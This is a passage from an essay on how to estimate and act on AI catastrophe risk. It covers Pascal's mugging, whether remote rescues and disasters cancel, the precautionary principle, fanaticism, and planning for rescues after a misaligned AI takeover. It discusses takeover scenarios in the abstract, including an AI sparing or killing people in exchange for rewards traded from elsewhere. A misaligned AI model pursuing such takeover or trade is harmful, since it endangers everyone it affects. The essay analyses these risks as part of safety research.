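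Finite stakes bring a new difficulty. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless he gets five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number of victims is so large that even a minute probability that it is real seems to justify paying. It is just as possible that paying would cause the deaths. But unless the two probabilities are exactly equal, the tiny difference between them, multiplied by the number of lives, outweighs everything else. In a comment on *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* by Pentashagon (2013), Yudkowsky added that we have no reason to expect the probabilities to match exactly, or to keep matching after each new piece of evidence.

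Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, defend cancellation in a dialogue. They start from Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for his wallet. Pascal gives this a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, so he can expect 100 happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. A passer-by then points out that someone else in the alley might reward Pascal just as richly for refusing. The mugger's trick is to draw attention to remote possibilities that favor handing over the wallet and away from the matching ones that favor keeping it.

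The passer-by allows Pascal to ignore a possibility only if an equally likely opposite possibility offsets it. A drive might conceivably make the climate better, but it is more likely to make it worse, so the harm doesn't cancel. The danger that the mugger will knock Pascal out doesn't cancel either. The mugger objects that the risk in each quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but stepping back lowers the risk in every one of them.

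Yudkowsky is probably right that opposite scenarios rarely balance exactly. Even the mugger's promise is evidence, though it may count against him, since a being with such powers would have little need for money. The imbalance matters to someone deciding whether to pay, because it is multiplied by the stakes, but a probability estimate doesn't include the stakes. If a strange rescue and its mirror scenario each have a chance below one in a million, together they can't move an estimate of 10% by more than 0.0001 percentage points, whether or not they cancel. Cancellation matters to the estimate only when there are many remote scenarios, or when they are more likely than that.

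### Manson's argument against precaution

The philosopher Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against an extreme form of the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Turner and Hartzell explain that, in Manson's analysis, every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much people must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. The version he calls the catastrophe principle requires the remedy if there is even a bare possibility that the activity will lead to catastrophic damage.

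Manson objects that the remedy the catastrophe principle demands might also lead to catastrophe. Cuts in carbon emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, and those governments could start a nuclear war. The principle would then forbid the cuts it demands. It would also both demand and forbid a pause in AI development, since a pause might prevent an AI takeover but might also deprive people of a system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic.

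This defeats any rule that acts on possibilities regardless of how likely they are, but it doesn't show that precaution is as dangerous as recklessness. Rendall answers that human extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, so probabilities still matter, and high emissions are much more likely than emission cuts to leave the world permanently impoverished. He also imagines that if the United States burned as much fossil fuel as it could, benevolent aliens who had so far kept out of human affairs might feel provoked into setting things right, a possibility few people would accept as an argument for burning more coal.

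A more natural remedy is to require better evidence before the principle applies. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, considers a formulation that requires a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which the activity could lead to catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the principle requires strong evidence, it will no longer cover the cases people wanted it for, in which the science is uncertain. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, considers a similar dilemma, that the principle is either vacuous or irrational depending on how people interpret it. He thinks earlier writers hadn't answered it adequately.

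A risk estimate can avoid the dilemma because it needs no threshold for taking a scenario seriously. Estimators can give a scenario a low probability if the evidence for it is weak. But they would be making a mistake if they applied the catastrophe principle one-sidedly, including any conceivable disaster but including a rescue only if its mechanism is known.

### No evidence, or evidence on both sides

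In *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains when opposite possibilities cancel, using the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. A descendant of one of those children might be a murderous dictator. But for every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. Greaves concludes that the two stories should have equal probabilities, so they give no reason to prefer either action.

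Greaves's argument relies on a restricted form of the principle of indifference, which Grossi also used in his survival-story calculation. The unrestricted form leads to contradictions. Suppose someone will take a book from a shelf, and you know only that its cover has a single colour. Red gets a probability of 50% if the options are "red" and "not red", but much less if they are red, blue, green and so on. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle is safe to use, but she thinks there are clear cases. For example, if you know only that a coin has two sides, any probability other than 50% for heads would be arbitrary.

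Equal probabilities don't mean that the actual effects will cancel. If a choice has 100 independent effects of the same size, each as likely to be good as bad, the number of good effects and the number of bad ones will differ by about 8 on average. With 10,000 effects, the average difference is about 80. The old lady's crossing may well matter enormously, but no one can tell in advance whether it will be for better or worse, so its expected effect is only the benefit to her.

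In other cases there are real arguments on both sides. Greaves takes the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Preventing a child's death changes the size of the population for decades, and the consequences could outweigh the benefit to the child. There are reasons to think a larger population would be harmful, and reasons to think it would be good. These reasons are quite different in kind, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other, and they aren't mirror images like the dictator stories. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and says that no remotely plausible principle requires a 50% probability just because the arguments are inconclusive.

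One response is to settle on a single number anyway. Greaves explores the alternative of holding a set of probabilities and remaining neutral between them, which in simple cases amounts to giving a range. Hájek and Jackson point out that people are often in this position over ordinary things, such as whether a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. They also consider that some claims may have no probability at all. That wouldn't help the cancellation argument either, because subtracting one undefined quantity from another doesn't give zero.

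### A simulator pair and a trade pair

The natural counterpart to simulators who stop an AI takeover is simulators who end a world that was going well. There is about as little evidence here as anywhere in the subject. The two scenarios aren't perfectly symmetric, though, because simulators might switch off a world out of boredom or lack of money, while a rescue has to be deliberate. On the other hand, anyone who simulates people presumably has some interest in them. The principle of indifference doesn't help much, because it gives rescue a probability of one half if the options are "help" and "harm", but one third if "keep watching" is added.

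The estimator can often leave this unresolved. Suppose she thinks there is at most a 0.1% chance that simulators would intervene in any given future before 2050. If helpful and harmful interventions are equally likely, e is 0.05%. This raises a 2% estimate by about 0.05 percentage points and lowers a 90% estimate by 0.04. Even if all the interventions were harmful, or all helpful, neither estimate would move by more than 0.1 points. The split matters only for someone near 0% or 100%. Adding equal chances of rescue and disaster would raise the strong optimist's estimate of doom from 0.01% to about 0.06%, six times as high.

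The two trade scenarios, by contrast, are a case of complex cluelessness, so the estimator isn't justified in assuming that they cancel. In the rescue, a misaligned AI spares people because someone elsewhere would give it something in return. In the mirror scenario, an AI that would have spared people kills them because someone would reward it for doing so. It is easier to imagine someone trading for people's lives than for their deaths, but there may be too few surviving worlds to offer enough, and offering anything may invite blackmail.

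Consider the risk of extinction, since the trade would probably leave people powerless. Suppose that, without any trade, a takeover would kill everyone 60% of the time. The estimator thinks trade would save people in between 5% and 40% of those cases, and that the reverse trade would kill them in between 0% and 5% of the others. Her most pessimistic combination is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%

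and her most optimistic is 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. Had she declared the question unanswerable and let the two sides cancel, she would have kept the original 60%, which is higher than anything she believes possible. Her range is wide, but it lies entirely on one side of the figure that looked neutral.

### Are good outcomes a small target?

People who reject equal odds often argue that far more things can go wrong than right. Gyges collects versions of this argument from Yudkowsky and others in *Counting Arguments and AI*. They argue that human minds are a tiny part of an immense space of possible minds, so a superintelligence with randomly chosen goals would almost certainly do nothing that people value. According to one passage, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however developers train it.

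Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that a working protein couldn't have arisen by chance because it is one arrangement among an astronomical number. But evolution doesn't pick proteins at random. The proteins that let people see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily. Similarly, AI developers start from human writing and from earlier systems they can study. Gyges grants that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but denies that the size of the space makes one inevitable.

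The small-target argument has the same weakness as the claim that good and bad cancel. Both apply the principle of indifference to possibilities that nobody has shown to be equally likely. Dividing the future into "good" and "bad" gives each a probability of one half, while dividing it into every goal that an AI could have gives good outcomes a probability near zero. Neither division is obviously correct, just as it isn't obvious whether to divide colours into "red" and "not red" or to list each colour separately.

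Gyges's reply also has a gap, because it shows that training isn't a random draw but not that training hits the target. A process that starts near human values could still miss them, and human writing contains plenty of cruelty. The argument for a small target therefore has to rest on evidence about what training does to an AI's goals, such as the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that weak preferences about people would get distorted. With that evidence, the argument is a good reason to lower the probability of rescues that depend on the AI's goals. It doesn't affect the probability of rescues in which a rival system interferes or the attack fails for technical reasons. A successful first takeover is also a small target, since many things have to go right, as in a first rocket launch.

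### Human effort and human incentives

Another argument in favour of the rescues is that almost everyone wants to survive, so people try to stop dangers they notice, and hardly anyone works to bring about extinction. Rendall describes how the economist William Nordhaus used this point against fears of a climate catastrophe. Nordhaus argued that a catastrophe would require the climate to be improbably sensitive to emissions, the damage to be improbably severe, and scientists and governments to stay improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared.

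This is a good reason to reject equal odds, but it affects some parts of the formula more than others. Most preventive work happens before a takeover, so a careful estimate of T already accounts for it. After a takeover, a misaligned AI would be working against the rescuers, and they would also have to meet the conditions nuclear analysts apply for warning, time and equipment. Disasters that don't involve a takeover leave people free to respond. Human effort should therefore lower h at least as much as it raises r. With a takeover probability of 20%, cutting h from 1% to 0.5% lowers the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, while raising r from 1% to 1.5% lowers it by only 0.1.

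How much effort people put into preventing a danger also depends on whether they have warning of it. Nordhaus's argument is therefore strongest for slow dangers with visible signs, such as people gradually handing decisions over to machines, and much weaker for an AI that behaves well until it is ready to act.

The last reason is that people who study AI risk for a living have more incentive to look for disasters than for rescues. A security researcher who finds a new way for AI to cause a disaster can publish it and may get funding to study it further. Someone who finds a new way for a disaster to fail gets less attention and risks looking complacent. These researchers' lists of disasters will therefore tend to be longer than their lists of rescues, even if equally many of each exist. Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive.

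These incentives make the length of a list poor evidence of how likely disasters are, though they don't change the likelihood itself. Suppose forty people each spend a year looking for disasters and find thirty between them, while two people each spend a year looking for rescues and find three. The disaster list is ten times as long, but the people looking for rescues found twice as many scenarios per person. This doesn't show that rescues are twice as common, because people tend to find the easy ones first. A fairer test would be to have the same few people spend a week on each list and then compare the total probability of what they found. Equal search is a good way to check whether one side has been neglected, though a whole research programme may do better to divide its effort unequally.

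## Using the estimate in a decision

An estimator who gives a rescue and a disaster 3% each can still have good reason to spend far more effort on one than the other, because the effort a scenario deserves depends partly on what is at stake. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a billion means 10 million.

Which risk to work on also depends on how much people can change each probability. Suppose a government can afford only one of two projects against the same kind of disaster. One would cut a 10% risk to 9.9%, and the other would cut a separate 1% risk to 0.5%. The smaller risk is the better target because the second project lowers it by 0.5 percentage points, five times the reduction from the first.

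The decision also depends on whether people can undo the damage. Suppose a company can release an AI system now or test it for a year first. There is a 1% chance that the system has a dangerous flaw. A safe system brings 1 unit of benefit if the company releases it now and 0.8 units if it waits. Testing has an 80% chance of catching a flaw, in which case the company scraps the system. Releasing a flawed system does 100 units of damage if the damage is permanent, but only 2 if people can repair it.

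| | Release now | Test for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 | 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.002 × 100 = 0.59 |
| People can repair it | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 | 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.002 × 2 = 0.79 |

The chance of a flaw is 1% either way, but the company should test first if the damage would be permanent and release at once if people could repair it. Testing has an advantage in the permanent case because the company can always release the system later but can't take back a release.

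### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

The results in the table are expected values, and few people object to using them for probabilities of this size. Using them becomes problematic when the probabilities are very small and the stakes very large. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares a charity that is certain to save one life with others that probably won't save anyone.

| Charity | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Expected lives saved |
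|---|---|---|---|
| A | Certain | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Z | 1 in 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10 |

By expected value, B, C and Z are equally good, and each is ten times as good as A. Many people would accept this for B, but choosing Z means letting someone die for practically nothing. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a big enough prize always makes such a gamble worthwhile, however small the chance of winning and however good the certain alternative.

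It is hard to say where between B and Z a sensible person should stop. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%.

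Each trade looks like a clear improvement, but the whole series is a disaster. After ten trades, the ticket gives a 99% chance of ten billion happy years. After 693, the chance is just below 50%. After 50,000, it is less than 1 in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: a tiny enough chance of success is never a reason to refuse, because some prize would make it better than any certain good.
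- Timidity: at some point, a slight drop in the chance of success is too high a price for any increase in the prize, however large.
- Non-transitivity: one option can be better than another, and that one better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is always an improvement overall, then the last ticket must be better than the first. Anyone who disagrees has to refuse one of the trades or accept that a series of improvements can end with a ticket no better than the first.

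Refusing to give up a little probability for a much larger payoff has odd consequences. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a device that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might refuse to let the chance fall to 9.9% for any number of extra lives. Beckstead and Thomas then change the device in small steps. After the first, it saves 10,000 people, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves 999. Each further step multiplies the main number by ten but saves one fewer person when the device malfunctions. Every step looks worth taking, yet a thousand of them lead to the trade the timid person refused, with a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and a 90.1% chance of saving no one.

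Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose someone can choose between a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000 happy lives and a 10% chance of creating a million. The second option is plainly better. Now suppose that whatever would make the second option succeed would also create 1,000 happy lives on a distant planet, regardless of what anyone on Earth does. Counting both planets, the first option gives a 10.1% chance of 1,000 lives, and the second gives a 10% chance of 1,001,000. Someone who won't accept that 0.1-point drop in probability, however many more lives it could bring, now has to choose the first option.

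### A defence of fanaticism, and a problem for it

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses arguments like these to defend the reckless answer without assuming that expected value is the right standard. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd to him too, but he argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse, partly because a donor's choice could then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

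He also doubts that intuition is a good guide to small probabilities. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million. This weakens the objection that fanaticism feels wrong, but it gives little support to fanaticism. If people can't intuitively distinguish such different probabilities, they are also likely to misjudge which unlikely outcomes are worth pursuing.

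Fanaticism can also lead people to give something up to get what they could have had anyway. Kosonen explains this with a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game creates two happy lives if that takes one toss, four if two, eight if three, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible outcomes adds one life to the expected value, so a fanatic would prefer a ticket for this game to any finite prize.

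Suppose she has a ticket for a slightly better version, which always creates one extra life. Once she learns the result, she will pay $100 to swap it for a new ticket to the ordinary game, because her result is finite. She can predict this, so she pays $50 beforehand to prevent the swap. She could have kept her better ticket for free by turning down both offers. Kosonen concludes that the debate over fanaticism is still unresolved.

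*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas by treating decision theory as a tool that people can stop using when the values become huge. This is reasonable for the devil's last trade, but it provides no way to decide where to stop between the tenth trade and the 50,000th.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton argues that people making decisions should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Proposed thresholds differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man of his time would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

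The main difficulty is that the answer depends on how finely people divide the possibilities. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars, from a loss of one dollar up to a prize of, say, a million dollars. Each result then has a probability of about 1 in a million, so someone using Buffon's threshold would have to ignore all of them, although the game is obviously worth playing.

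Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold can also make the value of a single prize depend on how finely we divide it into outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether "ten years of happy life" is one outcome or many, since those years could go in countless slightly different ways. A 50% chance of those years is well worth having if they count as one outcome, but looks worthless if they count as many and each one's probability falls below the threshold.

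Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the tails at each end, each with a total probability below the threshold. In Pruss's game, this removes only about the hundred lowest and the hundred highest payments. Because the threshold applies to the total probability of each tail, splitting an outcome into pieces no longer causes it to be ignored. Nuclear engineers similarly limit the total risk of everything they leave out.

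Tail discounting is still a form of timidity, so it has the drawbacks described above. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of it leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. A raffle with 100 equally likely tickets shows how a simpler rule can make preferences circular. Suppose we compare two options at a time and ignore any difference between them that has a probability below 2%.

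| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Tickets 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

A is better than B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. B is better than C, because C's only advantage over B has a 1% chance, which is too small to count. But C is also better than A, because A's only advantage over C has a 1% chance, and C pays a dollar more the rest of the time. So whichever of the three someone chooses, they will prefer another.

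Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who ignore risks below a threshold are indifferent to how small those risks are. A developer who ignores risks below 1 in 10,000 has no reason to spend even a dollar to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million, or to care whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or everyone.

### Does this apply to AI?

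A 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance that AI causes human extinction is far larger than the probabilities that make Pascal's mugging absurd. People reasonably take precautions against much smaller risks. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes caused by engine failure are far rarer, but pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off. One in a million is therefore a cautious lower limit for risks that people can treat in the ordinary way. The expert panel's estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 3,000 times higher.

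One person's decision, however, should depend on how much that person can change the risk. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a single researcher might lower it by only 1 in 10 million. With about 8 billion people alive, that would still save 800 lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. But the 1 in 10 million figure is a guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. That makes it a weaker basis for a decision than an equally small but well-measured chance of an asteroid impact.

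Kokotajlo (2018) points out that it is hard to find a theory on which people should not bother with the usual projects for protecting the long-term future but should still vote, wear seatbelts or build safer nuclear reactors. One vote may have about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election with ten million voters. The seatbelt comparison is less clear. If each trip has a 1 in 3 million chance of a fatal crash, 30,000 trips have a combined chance of about 1%, so a driver can see wearing a seatbelt as a single lifelong habit that guards against a substantial risk. AI researchers could likewise judge the work of their whole field together. Whether the stakes justify an individual's effort would then depend on whether that effort is judged alone or as part of the field's work.

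The worry about fanaticism is more serious when an argument relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so even a one in a quadrillion chance of averting it could seem to outweigh everything else. A sceptic can doubt that the future will contain so many people, and a high risk of extinction is a reason to doubt it. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that ignoring very small probabilities would not defeat the case for putting the far future first. But reducing a 1% risk to everyone now alive can be justified without putting the far future first.

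### Rules that favour caution

A government might prefer a precautionary rule to an expected value calculation. A usable rule has to allow some catastrophic risk. Most people support AI research even though it may raise the chance of a catastrophe, because it promises benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two natural ways of allowing such risk cause problems.

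One approach is to ignore small increases in catastrophic risk. Suppose a regulator ignores any increase below one percentage point. A company proposes ten upgrades to an AI system, each of which would add 0.2 points of risk and bring benefits large enough to make up for it. The regulator prefers each new version to the one before. But the final version is two points riskier than the original, so under the rule the original is better. The regulator's preferences are therefore not transitive, and the company can win approval, one upgrade at a time, for a change the regulator would reject as a whole.

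The other way is to accept any catastrophic risk below a fixed threshold. In Stefánsson's example, each chemical used in farming may be acceptable by itself, but the whole set may not be. Similarly, if the threshold is 1%, a regulator could approve three AI systems with a separate risk of 0.4% each and end up with a total of about 1.2%, even if the systems don't interact. To follow the rule reliably, the regulator would have to consider every system that anyone will ever submit, all at once.

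Stefánsson's proofs apply to rules for choosing between policies when people can at least say which of two outcomes is more likely. Supporters of precaution can also reject one of the proofs' assumptions. A regulator could set a limit on total risk and count each new system's risk towards it. This would stop small risks from accumulating unnoticed, but early applicants might use up the allowance before a more valuable system came along.

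### Rescues people can make likelier

A planner needs to know how much people could increase the chance of a rescue, whereas a forecaster needs to know only the chance itself. Suppose takeover has a 20% chance, and an emergency shutdown would currently stop 2% of takeovers. If drills and better equipment raised that to 7%, they would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, about as much as a project that cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 19%.

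Rescue by aliens might have the same 2% chance of success, but no one knows how to raise that chance, so it belongs in the forecast but not in the plan. It reduces the value of preventing a takeover by only 2%, since few takeovers would end well anyway. If a planner thought that half of all takeovers would end well whatever people did, preventing them would be worth only half as much.

People have at least some control over several of the stranger rescues. Developers could study which kinds of training make an AI care about human survival. Governments could draft a treaty now in case an alarming accident makes a ban politically possible. These efforts are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of rescue enough, and a planner can compare how many percentage points they and ordinary safety work would each add to the chance of survival.

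Some good surprises can't be named in advance. Yudkowsky thought people could best prepare for the miracle he hoped for by doing as well as possible on the path they expect. In a post published on April Fools' Day, he called this "dying with dignity". *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, from Secular Solstice, quotes his measure of dignity, humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one unit.

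Measuring progress in log odds of survival encourages people to keep working when the outlook is terrible, but it can mislead someone who isn't sure how bad things are. Suppose she thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. One project would help only in the grim case, by raising 0.1% to 0.2%. Another would help only in the hopeful case, by raising 50% to 60%. The first project scores higher in log odds, at about 1 bit to 0.6, but the second adds a hundred times as much to the overall chance of survival.

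In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish objects that Yudkowsky's phrase is demotivating, even for someone who accepts that doom is very likely and wants to maximise those log odds. In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player with only one out should play as though that card is coming, since nothing else can help. For AI, this means looking for the specific unlikely ways humanity could still win and working to make use of them.

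The two kinds of advice overlap considerably, and which is better depends on how well people know which good surprises might rescue them. Suppose there are ten possible good surprises, each with a 2% chance, and no two can happen together. If people could currently exploit any of them 20% of the time, the chance of rescue is 4%. General preparation, such as building a trustworthy team that can act quickly, might raise the 20% to 30% for all ten, and the chance of rescue to 6%. Preparing thoroughly for one surprise might raise the chance of exploiting it to 90%, but the total chance of rescue would rise only to 5.4%. The specialised plan would be better if that surprise had a 4% chance rather than 2%.

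Unlike a card player, who can count the remaining cards, we also have no complete list of the ways humanity could survive. A losing player who wrongly believes that only one card can save her may give up a position she could have won with ordinary play. A desperate plan with a 1% chance of saving humanity is a bad idea if it eliminates a 5% chance that cooperation between governments would have saved it.

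### Too many convenient assumptions

A planner who expects failure can easily start assuming whatever her plan needs to work. She might reason that humanity is doomed unless AI progress is slow, so she may as well assume it will be slow. When she finds that her plan also needs close cooperation between rival governments, and later that it needs alignment to be easy, she assumes those for the same reason. If the three assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true, the plan has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of working.

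The assumptions may make each other more likely. If slow progress gave governments a 40% chance of cooperating, and the two together gave researchers a 25% chance of finding alignment easy, the chance of all three holding would be 1%. That is ten times higher, but the plan would still be worse than one that had a 2% chance of working without any lucky assumptions.

The false assumptions can also spread to other decisions. Someone who has planned for years around slow progress may dismiss signs that progress is fast, or advise others to put off work that is already urgent. She can avoid this and still keep her plan if she records the assumption as a 10% possibility and uses that figure in all her other decisions. Before she adds another unlikely assumption, she should multiply the probabilities of all her assumptions together and compare the result with what the same effort could achieve if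 none of them came true.
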